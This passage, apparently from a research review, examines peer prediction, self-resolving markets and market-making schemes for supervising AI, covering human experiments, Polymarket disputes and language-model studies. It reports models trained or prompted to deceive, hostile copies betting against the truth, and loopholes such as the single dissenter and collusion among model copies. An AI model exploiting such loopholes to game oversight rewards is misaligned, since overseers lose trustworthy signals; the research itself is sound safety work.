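| First | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | About 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| Second | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Third | $0.80 | $0.90 | Under 5%, with one player naming the other sweet | None |
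| Fourth | $0.15 | $0.50 | Under 2% | None |

In the last two versions, players mostly avoided uninformative agreements, but no group settled on honesty. Under the third rule, more than half of the players ended up claiming each sweet about equally often, regardless of which one they had received. They may have been confused, since the rule was complicated. The result still counts against designs that rely on making uninformative equilibria unprofitable, such as the self-resolving market, because removing the reward for uninformative agreement did not make these players honest.

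A fifth group of people played alone and received $0.90 a round whatever they claimed. Two-thirds of them were honest for the whole game.

That comparison makes the flat fee look better than it should. Telling the truth took no effort because players only had to repeat what they had been given, whereas a forecaster often has to do hours of research. Players on a flat fee also had no partners to watch or imitate, while those in the other games played with the same partners for 20 or 30 rounds, which gave them time to find a profitable pattern. Gao and colleagues suggest testing tasks in which honesty takes effort, and changing the partners after every round.

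### When honesty takes work

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee tested a payment scheme on a task of that kind. In the scheme, each answer to a yes-or-no question is a bet on how many others will give the same answer. *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information*, an earlier paper by Peker, described this as trading in an asset. Everyone first sees the share of "yes" answers that people expect. Someone who answers "yes" earns the actual share minus the expected share, and someone who answers "no" earns the reverse. If the expected share is 60% and 82% of people say "yes", each "yes" earns 22 pence and each "no" loses 22 pence.

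The scheme pays for answers that turn out to be more common than expected, so a person with a minority view can still profit by reporting it. Suppose people expect 10% of guests to complain about a hotel. A guest who had a bad stay should raise that estimate, perhaps to 15%, and so expects to profit by complaining even though most guests will not complain.

In *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025), 210 American students each guessed ten times which of two boxes a computer had chosen. Before guessing, they could see one ball drawn from the chosen box only if they first counted the zeros in a grid of digits. Many students counted even when they received a flat fee. Paying them for correct guesses raised the share of tasks in which they counted by 23 percentage points. Paying them based on how their guesses compared with other people's raised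 it by 14 to 16 points, roughly two-thirds as much.

People who had seen a ball usually chose the box it pointed to, even when they were paid a flat fee. The payments therefore increased effort more than honesty, since most people were honest anyway. This fits the Halloween game, where the flat fee did well because effort didn't matter.

In a second experiment, during the COVID-19 pandemic, 642 students in Britain answered eight questions about behaviour that people might prefer to hide. The questions covered situations that official guidance advised against, such as standing within two metres of somebody in a queue. The previous week's answers set the expected share. When asked whether this had happened at least once in the past week, students who bet on the answers admitted to it 8 to 11 percentage points more often than those on a flat fee. A third group saw the previous week's figures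 but did not bet, and its answers did not clearly differ from the flat-fee group's. Betting made no clear difference when students were asked whether something had happened at least twice.

Baillon and colleagues interpret the extra admissions as greater honesty, but nobody could check them, and the bets may instead have encouraged false ones. In the first week, the expected share came from a survey that paid a flat fee, so anyone who thought the new payments would make others more candid had a reason to answer "yes" regardless of what they had done.

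The scheme also discourages the simplest kind of collusion by cancelling every bet if all the answers are the same. But a single dissenter restores the payments. If the expected share is 60% and 99 people out of 100 say "yes", each of the 99 earns 39 pence, even if they haven't looked at anything.

The scheme's simplicity is part of its appeal. Lehmann reviews more than 25 ways of paying for answers that nobody can check and concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet, largely because people do not understand most of them. Many experiments have avoided this problem by telling participants only that honesty will earn them the most, which often works. In one experiment that Lehmann describes, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, but 47% when told that honest answers paid best. People who really had to donate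 gave 44%. Participants in such experiments never learn the payment rule, so the results are evidence about their trust in the researchers' assurance.

### Predicting people who are trying to be right

Ezra Karger, who later helped design the self-resolving market, had also worked on a method that relies on the quality of its forecasters. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes dividing forecasters with good track records into separate groups and paying each forecaster for predicting the other group's median forecast.

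In their example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling, and each of these is an equilibrium. But suppose everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the careful work, and expects anyone who does it to reach the same number. The other two can then win only by doing the work themselves, even if they don't know who the conscientious one is.

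The first test compared this kind of payment with payment for accuracy. In it, 1,284 people from the survey site Prolific answered ten questions about the coming weeks, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. Some competed for prizes based on the real outcomes. Others competed to match the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. A control group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference.

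| Group | Error of the median forecaster, best estimates | Error of the median forecaster, whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reward for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Reward for matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Errors are measured in standard deviations from the control group's average, and lower is better. The two rewards worked equally well for people's best estimates, and both worked better than the lottery. When Karger and colleagues also scored how well people judged their own uncertainty, rewarding them based on the outcome worked slightly better.

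This was an easier test than a self-resolving market would face, because the superforecasters were offered a prize for matching the outcome, which tied the reference forecasts to the truth. Lehmann also notes that participants may well have trusted the panel more than their own judgement. The result supports paying ordinary forecasters to predict trusted ones, but it does not show what happens when nobody in the chain is rewarded for being right.

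A second test removed that link. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how many American lives 13 policies or combinations of policies would save from COVID-19. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close their estimates were to the other team's median. The teams did not communicate, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. A mask mandate and a strict three-week stay-at-home order both ranked well above a $20 billion vaccine prize.

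Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because both teams had read the same news and the same epidemiological models. Nobody can observe what the untried policies would have done, but the forecasters also estimated deaths without any change in policy. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the United States reported just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, and deaths had reached almost three times that by the end of September. Karger and colleagues found later studies that supported parts of the policy ranking, though several found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders.

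Most of the forecasters seem to have answered the questions as asked. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, usually close to their true belief.

Forecasters can also have a reason to leave out what only they know. For example, someone who has read a useful article in a little-known language should ignore it if the other team is unlikely to have found it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. The article's effect on the other team's forecast still depends on whether the person who finds it can convince their teammates.

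All such experiments depend on what people believe about their payment while they are forecasting. Lehmann describes a study of box-office takings that rewarded people for being close to the median guess, but finds it unclear how much the participants knew about this rule. A market's organiser can also change the payment rule after trading has ended. If scientists were trading on whether some studies would replicate, and the replications ran late, the organiser might pay everybody according to the final prices. The market would then have settled on its own prices, but the traders would have been betting on real results. Its accuracy would therefore be weak evidence of how people trade when they know that no result is coming.

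### Disputes on real platforms

Public prediction markets sometimes face a question that no outcome can settle. When a Polymarket contract ends, somebody proposes an answer and stakes money on it. If others keep disputing the proposal, it goes to a weighted vote of token holders, as happened with the question about the Ukrainian president's suit. Voters on the losing side forfeit a small amount to those on the winning side, so voters who care only about this payment should choose whatever they expect the majority to choose. This makes the system a form of peer prediction. A large difference from the experiments is that the voters may also have bets on the contract they are judging.

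The Venezuelan presidential election of July 2024 produced one such dispute. The electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results. The opposition published tally sheets that showed a large victory for its candidate, Edmundo González. Polymarket's rules made official information from Venezuela the primary source but also allowed a consensus of credible reporting. The token holders chose González, even though Maduro stayed in power.

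The rules did not cover a contradiction between their two sources. A judge with no stake could have defended either answer, because it was unclear whether "win" in the contract meant getting the most votes or being declared the winner. Better incentives for the voters would not have removed that ambiguity. The bet on the suit was similarly ambiguous, because people disagreed about what counts as a suit.

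A dispute in March 2025 had more to do with incentives. Traders had bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The token holders settled the contract as "yes" in late March, although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. Critics traced about a quarter of the votes to one holder with several accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules but refused to give refunds.

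Voters' motives are hard to know. A token holder who would forfeit $100 for voting with the minority, but has $10,000 at stake on "yes", has an obvious reason to vote "yes". But a large holder can also sway people who have no bet, because if they expect that holder's side to win, voting with it protects their own tokens. Everybody on Polymarket knows who will decide, unlike traders in a self-resolving market, who do not know who will make the last forecast.

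Some contracts avoid disputes by settling on a number that is easy to look up but doesn't measure what the contract is about. Asterisk gives the example of Kalshi's weekly contracts on which AI model is best, which settle on the rankings from Arena, a site where visitors vote on models' answers. AI experts do not consider those rankings a credible measure of quality. A trader gains nothing from knowing that a lower-ranked model is better unless the visitors notice too. This brings back the original problem with RLHF, because traders earn money by predicting what people approve of.

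### From people to AI traders

The encouraging results depend partly on habits people already had. Most players on a flat fee told the truth although it earned them nothing extra, and most of the superforecasters reported what they believed although the scoring allowed them to do otherwise. A language model may start out with similar habits from its earlier training. But if developers then train it on a reward for agreement, they will reinforce whatever earns that reward, and honesty will last only if it earns at least as much reward as the alternatives.

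Models would also get far more practice than people. The players in the Halloween game found a profitable agreement within 20 rounds without talking, while a model in training might go through many thousands of rounds. Models may understand complicated payment rules better than people do. That would reduce the confusion that Lehmann blames for much of the weak evidence, but it would make loopholes such as the single dissenter easier to find.

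Separating the participants is also harder when they are copies of one model. Karger and colleagues rely on teams that cannot communicate and do not know who is on the other side. Two copies of one model can reach the same answer without communicating, because they reason in the same way. That might help them both take the question at face value, as the urn traders did, but it would help them just as much to settle on a shortcut. It also makes their agreement less informative than agreement between two teams of people, who have different backgrounds and may have read different things.

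Paying people to predict a trusted group's judgments can work almost as well as paying them for the truth, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI supervision. The method depends little on the forecasters' characters, because they only need to expect the trusted group to be right. A developer would still need such a group, and in scalable oversight the questions may be too hard for any group of people to be trusted to answer them.

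## Experiments on whether trading makes language models more accurate

Cameron Holmes built the first implementation of Hubinger's training loop in June 2024 for a course on AI alignment. Openly available language models could play both M and Adv. But the code had no reinforcement learning and never updated the models, and Holmes says the project falls short of testing whether the proposal works.

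### One model in both roles

In November 2025, Gho and colleagues ran the loop on a larger scale, again using only prompting. One model plays both M and Adv. As M, it picks one of two claims, explains its reasoning and gives a probability. As Adv, it reads this and writes one sentence meant to move the probability as far as possible, but it is told not to make up information. M then judges again after reading Adv's arguments. The loop ends after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three predictions are within 0.2 of one another. No person takes part, and neither role earns a reward.

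The stopping rule is loose. If M goes from 0.45 to 0.50 and then to 0.60, the answer has changed from "no" to "yes", but the loop treats this as an equilibrium and stops.

Sixteen models answered questions from five sets with known answers. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, Scruples has everyday dilemmas from an online advice forum, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests general knowledge. The other two sets come from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions. The table shows the average gain in accuracy from M's first answer to its last, in percentage points.

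| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, commonsense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen (7 models) | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama (4 models) | 5.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

(The −1.0 for the GPT models is the paper's figure. Its results for the five individual models average −0.3, and they average −1.0 only without GPT-4.1-nano.)

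The last answer was more accurate than the first in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. The change in accuracy varied widely between models. The biggest Llama model gained 17.0 points on TruthfulQA, while the other three Llama models gained 1.0 on average. Among the Qwen models, the one with 8 billion parameters gained 14.0 points on average across the five sets, the smallest gained almost nothing, and the largest gained 6.5. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gained 0.5 points on TruthfulQA and lost accuracy on the other four sets, by up to 3.3 points.

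Gho and colleagues suggest that the smallest models cannot weigh the arguments properly, while the largest have less room to improve because their first answers are usually right. Adv's instructions probably also hurt the large models. In the paper's sample prompt, M has to say whether it was wrong to clean the dishes with dishwashing liquid, and its prediction is already 0, meaning it is certain that it was not. Adv can therefore move the prediction only by arguing for the wrong answer. The more often M starts out confident and correct, the more often Adv has to try to mislead it, which is worrying for a method intended for very capable models.

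The gains were also measured by comparing up to ten judgements with a single one. If a model had an independent 60% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, the majority answer from nine attempts would be right 73% of the time, with no trader involved. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so voting would help them less. Even so, to credit the gains to the trader, we would need to compare it with a model that used the same amount of computation to answer repeatedly or to check its own work.

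Gho and colleagues also say that market making was up to 8 percentage points more accurate than debate, but they don't give the debate scores or rules. They say debate sometimes improved accuracy more, even though market making ended up at least as accurate. In those cases, the debates must have started from less accurate answers, so the 8 points may partly reflect different starting points.

### Traders who know different things

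Markets should help more when traders have different information, since two copies of a model given the same question have little to share. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this with three language models trading in an LMSR market. They bet on whether a company's profits would exceed a million, which depended on three yes-or-no facts. Each fact was equally likely to be yes or no, and the traders together had information on all three.

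In the easiest version, the company reaches the target if at least two facts are "yes", and each trader knows one fact. A first trader who sees a "yes" should move the price from 0.50 to 0.75. A second trader who also sees a "yes" can infer the first trader's fact from that price, and should move the price to 1.

The hardest version is much trickier. The company reaches the target only if exactly two facts are "yes", and each trader knows two of the three. In fact all three are "yes", so the right price is 0. The first two traders each see two "yes" facts and cannot tell whether the third makes it two or three, so they should leave the price at 0.50. The third trader can work out the answer from their inaction:

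1. Suppose the fact hidden from the third trader were "no". The second trader would then have seen one "yes" and one "no".
2. If the fact hidden from the second trader had also been "no", the first trader would have seen two "no" facts and moved the price to 0.
3. The first trader left the price at 0.50, so the second trader would have known that exactly two facts were "yes" and moved the price to 1.
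4. The second trader did not do so. The fact hidden from the third trader must therefore be "yes", and the price should be 0.

Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight models in January 2026, using both teams of identical models and mixed teams. In the median market, the correct outcome was priced at almost 1 in the two easier versions, 0.73 in the third and 0.50 in the hardest, no better than an uninformed market's opening price. The average was much worse than the median because some markets ended with the correct outcome priced near 0. More capable teams made fewer of these extreme errors. Results did not clearly change when traders could post public messages, had more rounds or were told which factors had mattered in earlier markets.

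In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions but not in the hardest. In the hardest version, they tended to leave the price near 0.50, whereas weaker models had often been confidently wrong.

The proofs about self-resolving markets assume that traders can infer from each forecast what its author saw. That assumption failed in Galanis's hardest markets, even though the real answer settled every bet and the traders received their information for free. Galanis only described the payments to the models in a prompt, and models trained on the profits might learn to reason further.

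The messages also give some evidence about planning. Galanis told some traders to maximise their profit over the whole market and others to consider only the current round, but this made no clear difference to their behaviour. Traders generally wrote much more in their private notes than they shared with the others. They revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-round markets, as if the market ended every three rounds. A trader that planned well would hold back until its own last turn. Hubinger wanted Adv to ignore future rounds, and these models mostly seemed to do so, but because they were unable to plan, which further training could change.

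### Testing with a weaker judge

Neither of these experiments had a judge weaker than the models it supervised. M and Adv were equally capable in the one by Gho and colleagues, and Galanis's markets needed no judge. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, built software for comparing oversight methods when the judge is weaker. (Sudhir is also the first author of the work on recursive information markets.)

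They argue that a judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on a sample of school maths problems, it chose the right one over 90% of the time. A judge that simply believed whatever the stronger model said would be just as accurate, but it would not be supervising the model and would not catch a lie. The same objection applies to the gains in M's accuracy, which could come from models that already tend to argue for the truth.

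Sudhir and colleagues instead measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. They run the method twice on each question, once with the model defending the right answer and once with it defending a wrong one, and calculate the agent score difference:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Each *p* is the probability that the judge gives to the answer the model defended. If the judge gives 0.8 to the truthful model's answer and 0.6 to the lying model's, the difference between the logarithms is 0.29. The experiment used squared errors instead of logarithms, which makes the score twice the gap between the two probabilities. The maximum score is therefore 2, and this example would score 0.4.

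The test used 100 school maths problems with invented wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and three stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, supplied the arguments. The two Claude models also ran with a calculator, which the judge never had.

| What the judge sees | Score | Gap between the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One side's argument | 1.23 | 0.61 |
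| One side, which the judge can question | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| A debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |

Letting the judge hear only one side, which resembles ordinary RLHF, rewarded honesty no more than letting the judge decide alone. Letting the judge ask questions did much worse, apparently because it gave the stronger model a chance to change the judge's mind. Debate did best, but the improvement was modest. The judge gave the right answer an average probability of 0.81 without arguments and 0.86 with the best form of debate.

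Sudhir and colleagues list market making among the proposals for scalable oversight but did not test it. A similar test could measure how far M's prediction moves when Adv argues for a true answer and when it argues for a false one. The test would still rely on models told to lie, and their lies may not resemble those a model learns because they are rewarded. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that debate's theoretical guarantees apply only once the debaters have finished training on the judge's verdicts, so an experiment that only prompts them is a proxy for debate between fully trained debaters.

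### Training models with peer prediction

Qiu and colleagues trained a model using rewards from a much weaker one, the expert, which scores each answer by how much it helps to predict the other answers. The expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as each participant. The participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive. They answered questions from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

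The researchers first trained a copy of Llama on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then collected 120,000 pairs of answers, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question, and trained the model to prefer the high-scoring one. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a judge rate the answers directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters. The same training had little effect on a Llama that had not been trained to deceive.

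The scheme can work with a weak expert because the expert doesn't have to decide who is right. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can solve the case alone gains little from a witness, but one who can't has to rely on the testimony, so an honest witness helps a lot and a dishonest one does more damage. In their tests, direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were over 100 times larger than the expert. The same trend appeared with the misleading model that Wen and colleagues had trained with RLHF.

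Using a stronger expert can make scores track correctness less well. In one test, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion, where direct judging reached 0.24. Results also varied by subject: the correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer would have to check some answers to find out where the scheme fails.

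The training experiment was also fairly easy because three of the four participants were honest, so an answer could score well by resembling the majority. Qiu and colleagues addressed this in separate tests of the scoring, one with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models and another with models from different families. Weaker experts still had an advantage. When the expert had 7 billion parameters and at least half of the participants were deceptive, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones. With a 360-million-parameter expert, a participant could raise its score on average by switching to honesty, even when most of the others were deceptive.

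Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, used no separate judge. Three small models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, answer a maths question in turn, each reading the answers before it. The last answer then serves as the reference, much as the last forecast settles a self-resolving market. (Yiling Chen worked on both designs.) Write *x* for the question, *y*ᵢ for an earlier answer and *y*_N for the last one. The earlier answer's score is

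$$r_i = \log p(y_N \mid x, y_i) - \log p(y_N \mid x)$$

where the model that wrote *y*ᵢ supplies both probabilities. The score shows how much its own answer helps it to predict the final one.

After five passes through the questions, average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of maths problems. Models of 3 to 8 billion parameters improved by similar amounts. The gains levelled off as training went on. According to Feng and colleagues, neither ordinary self-training nor training on majority votes explains them.

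However, the score does not work as a reward for being informative. Training makes each model more likely to repeat its own answer, and this effect weakens as the score rises. An answer that scores −3 gets a weight of 0.73, while one that scores 3 gets 0.27. Feng and colleagues say the larger update moves a poorly matching model towards the group's answer, but the paper's formula makes the model more likely to repeat the answer it just gave. The improvement may instead come from learning to write answers after reading other models' attempts, since the models change places after each pass and each takes a turn writing the final answer. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that rewarding models for informative answers makes them more accurate.

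*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* applies peer prediction without changing the models' weights. One model produces answers, and several models built on different base models evaluate them. Each evaluator is scored on how much its reports reveal about the other evaluators' reports, without using correct answers.

### How well AI forecasts when an outcome arrives

AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters on questions that get settled. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within what chance could produce. They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every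 bot.

Other comparisons gave similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that AI models and superforecasters were about equally skilled on a separate set of questions. In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

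Knowing which forecasters to trust made a large difference. The ten best bots almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. Identifying the best ten requires a record of how bots did on settled questions, and a supervisor has no such record for questions that nobody can check. Some bots may be just as reliable on those questions, but their forecasting record doesn't show that they are.

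Developers can also use settled questions for training. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes models rewarded by a proper scoring rule once the outcome is known. One with 14 billion parameters matched the accuracy of larger frontier models and was better at judging its own uncertainty. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and let it search for information before answering. The error in its stated confidence fell by 31%, its accuracy rose, and its average number of searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

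A market price can replace the outcome as the training target, so developers don't have to wait for the event. The survey describes the choice as a tradeoff between variance and bias. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the market says 65%. A model trained on the price gets a target of 0.65 every time, which is slightly wrong. One trained on outcomes gets a target of 1 or 0, which is far from 0.70 in any single case but averages about 0.70 over many similar questions. A price can be a useful target because traders expect a real outcome to settle their bets. A developer would not have that reason to trust the price in a market that settles itself.

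No AI laboratory has publicly reported using market making, a self-resolving market or peer prediction to train a released model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, including debate, which has had far more experimental work than markets.

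## Experiments on shared errors, hostile traders and collusion among language models

A market can be more accurate than its traders only if their mistakes differ. The proofs about self-resolving markets assume such differences, but copies of one model tend to get the same questions wrong. Begin and colleagues measured how much these shared errors matter in an LMSR market among language models. They settled the models' bets using known correct answers, so the test was easier than a market without an outcome would be.

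### What ten copies of one model are worth

All ten traders were copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model. Each question paired a correct answer from TruthfulQA with a wrong one, and the copies took turns trading on it for three rounds. On its turn, a copy saw the current prices, chose an answer and stated its confidence. If its confidence was higher than the answer's price, a program spent a share of the copy's money equal to the difference on that answer. For example, a copy that was 90% sure of an answer priced at 0.60 would spend 30% of its money. Each copy started with $100 and kept its winnings and losses over 50 questions.

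The market was right on 67.6% of questions, while one copy answering alone was right on 70.2%. That gap is within the margin of error, and other runs with ten honest traders scored 68.0% and 70.4%. These results give no evidence that trading improved accuracy, though it may not have reduced it either.

The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 would mean errors on exactly the same questions. Begin and colleagues convert this into an effective number of forecasters, the number of independent forecasters who would carry as much information as the group:

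$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Here *N* is the number of traders and *ρ* is the correlation. The formula comes from survey statistics. If each forecast has an error variance of *σ*², the average of *N* forecasts has a variance of *σ*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)/*N*. *N*_eff is the number of independent forecasts whose average would have the same variance. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.70 count as 10/7.3, or about 1.4 forecasters. Adding more copies at that correlation cannot raise *N*_eff above 1/*ρ*, or about 1.43. In the experiment, accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6% as the market grew from 5 traders to 40.

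With traders about as accurate as Llama, 45 later signals would keep distortion in a self-resolving market under 0.01. By the formula for the effective number, those 45 signals count as only 1.4 independent signals if they all come from copies of Llama. The comparison is rough, because a market price gives richer traders more weight than a plain average does, and Begin and colleagues treat the effective number only as a proxy.

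Even when the copies answered separately, their errors had a correlation of about 0.6, so following each other's trades does not fully explain the shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) helps to explain this correlation. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. On each question, the copies of a model behaved like independent attempts scattered around an average answer. But that average was usually wrong. For example, all the models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Combining more attempts removes only the scatter, not the error in the average.

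For the median model, teams of thirty copies therefore had only 1.7% less error than a single copy. If each model's attempts had been centred on the truth, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%. Three rounds of discussion brought the copies' answers much closer together but left the shared error unchanged. No market was involved, but a market of copies has the same problem. Its price may settle quickly on the answer the model tends to give, and this agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

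### How preference training raises the correlation

Begin and colleagues tested two possible sources of the correlation. The first was temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and barely changed accuracy, but ten copies were still equivalent to only 1.7 independent forecasters. Raising it to 1.5 lowered the correlation to 0.21 but also lowered accuracy to 61.9%.

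Preference training was the other possible cause. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the preferred one, without a separate reward model. Some developers release copies of a model saved before and after this step, so researchers can isolate the effect of DPO.

| Model | Correlation before DPO | Correlation after DPO | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
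|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Tulu models give the better estimate because Princeton's model was barely better than guessing before DPO, and random guesses are uncorrelated. Training Tulu 3 further with rewards for answers that a program could check made little difference.

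Begin and colleagues conclude that markets become more uniform as models become more aligned. That is a fair reading of the correlations, but a higher correlation is not a loss in itself. If a model has a 60% chance of being right on every question, with independent errors, its correlation is 0 and the majority answer from 101 copies would be right about 98% of the time. If it is instead always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest, its correlation is 1 and a thousand copies do no better than one. Preference training moves a model towards the second case by making its answers more consistent. But it also made the larger Tulu model ten points more accurate, so a developer who skipped it to get a more varied market could easily get a worse one.

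### Mixing models and roles

Traders from different model families shared fewer errors than copies of the same model. The correlation between their errors was 0.40 across pairs drawn from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM, compared with 0.68 for copies. At a correlation of 0.40, ten traders are equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters, and adding more traders could not raise that figure above 2.5.

Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, did nearly as well. The correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, and the market's accuracy was 73.2% compared with 70.4% without roles, a difference that chance could explain. Running the copies at different temperatures lowered the correlation about as much, but accuracy dropped to 66.0%.

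Diversity also has a drawback if some of the models are worse than others. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with teams of a single model, but none of the thousands of mixtures they tried clearly beat a team of the best model alone. A supervisor would need to know which model was best to use such a team, so mixing may be the safer choice on questions nobody can check.

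The benefit of mixing models may shrink as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), seven models made trading decisions in 64 scenarios, and pairs of more capable models deviated from the obvious trade in more similar ways. Pairs from the same developer were not clearly more similar, but the study had only 21 pairs and could have missed a difference.

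Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in a single asset, gradually replacing traders who bought and sold at random with language models. The models could see a signal of the asset's true value, and the price tracked that value more closely as their number grew. The researchers then gave every trader the same eight pieces of commentary, all saying that the signal was 25 to 30% too high. In a market made up entirely of language models, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral. The experiment shows how the same misleading commentary can push all the traders in one direction, leaving nobody to profit by correcting the price, although the market was not an LMSR market.

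Shared errors would also affect the judges who settle markets. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested how well groups of models could determine the outcomes of prediction-market questions. Correlations between different models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. A vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4% of the time, one percentage point better than the best single model. Letting the models discuss their answers reduced accuracy to about 76%, because confident models talked others out of correct answers. The models were still right 97.9% of the time when they were unanimous and confident, which happened on nearly half of the questions. These questions had public answers, though, and agreement may be weaker evidence on questions where all the models lack the same knowledge.

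### Traders who bet against the truth

Begin and colleagues next told some of the ten copies to identify the true answer and bet against it. They compared the market with a form of debate in which ten copies answer, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. This form of debate has no judge, unlike the one Irving and colleagues proposed.

| Honest copies out of ten | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
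|---|---|---|
| 9 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate was more accurate than the market when most copies were honest, and less accurate when most were hostile. The two margins of error overlap in every row except the last. The paper also gives 67.6% as the accuracy of the market with ten honest copies, so the top figure may belong to that market instead. When at least half of the copies were hostile, both methods were less accurate than a single honest copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

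This partly reverses the earlier claim by Gho and colleagues, some of whom worked on both studies, that market making is more accurate than debate. They had tested Hubinger's scheme without hostile participants. Debate did better than an LMSR market in which ten mostly honest copies traded.

The market was right 59.6% of the time even with nine out of ten traders working against it, partly because the hostile copies shared Llama's misconceptions. When they bet against what they took to be the truth, they sometimes bet on the correct answer. Traders who bet on wrong answers also lost money, which left them with less to spend on later questions, but this happened only because correct answers settled the bets. In a market settled by its own last forecast, a hostile majority could make money by agreeing on a false answer.

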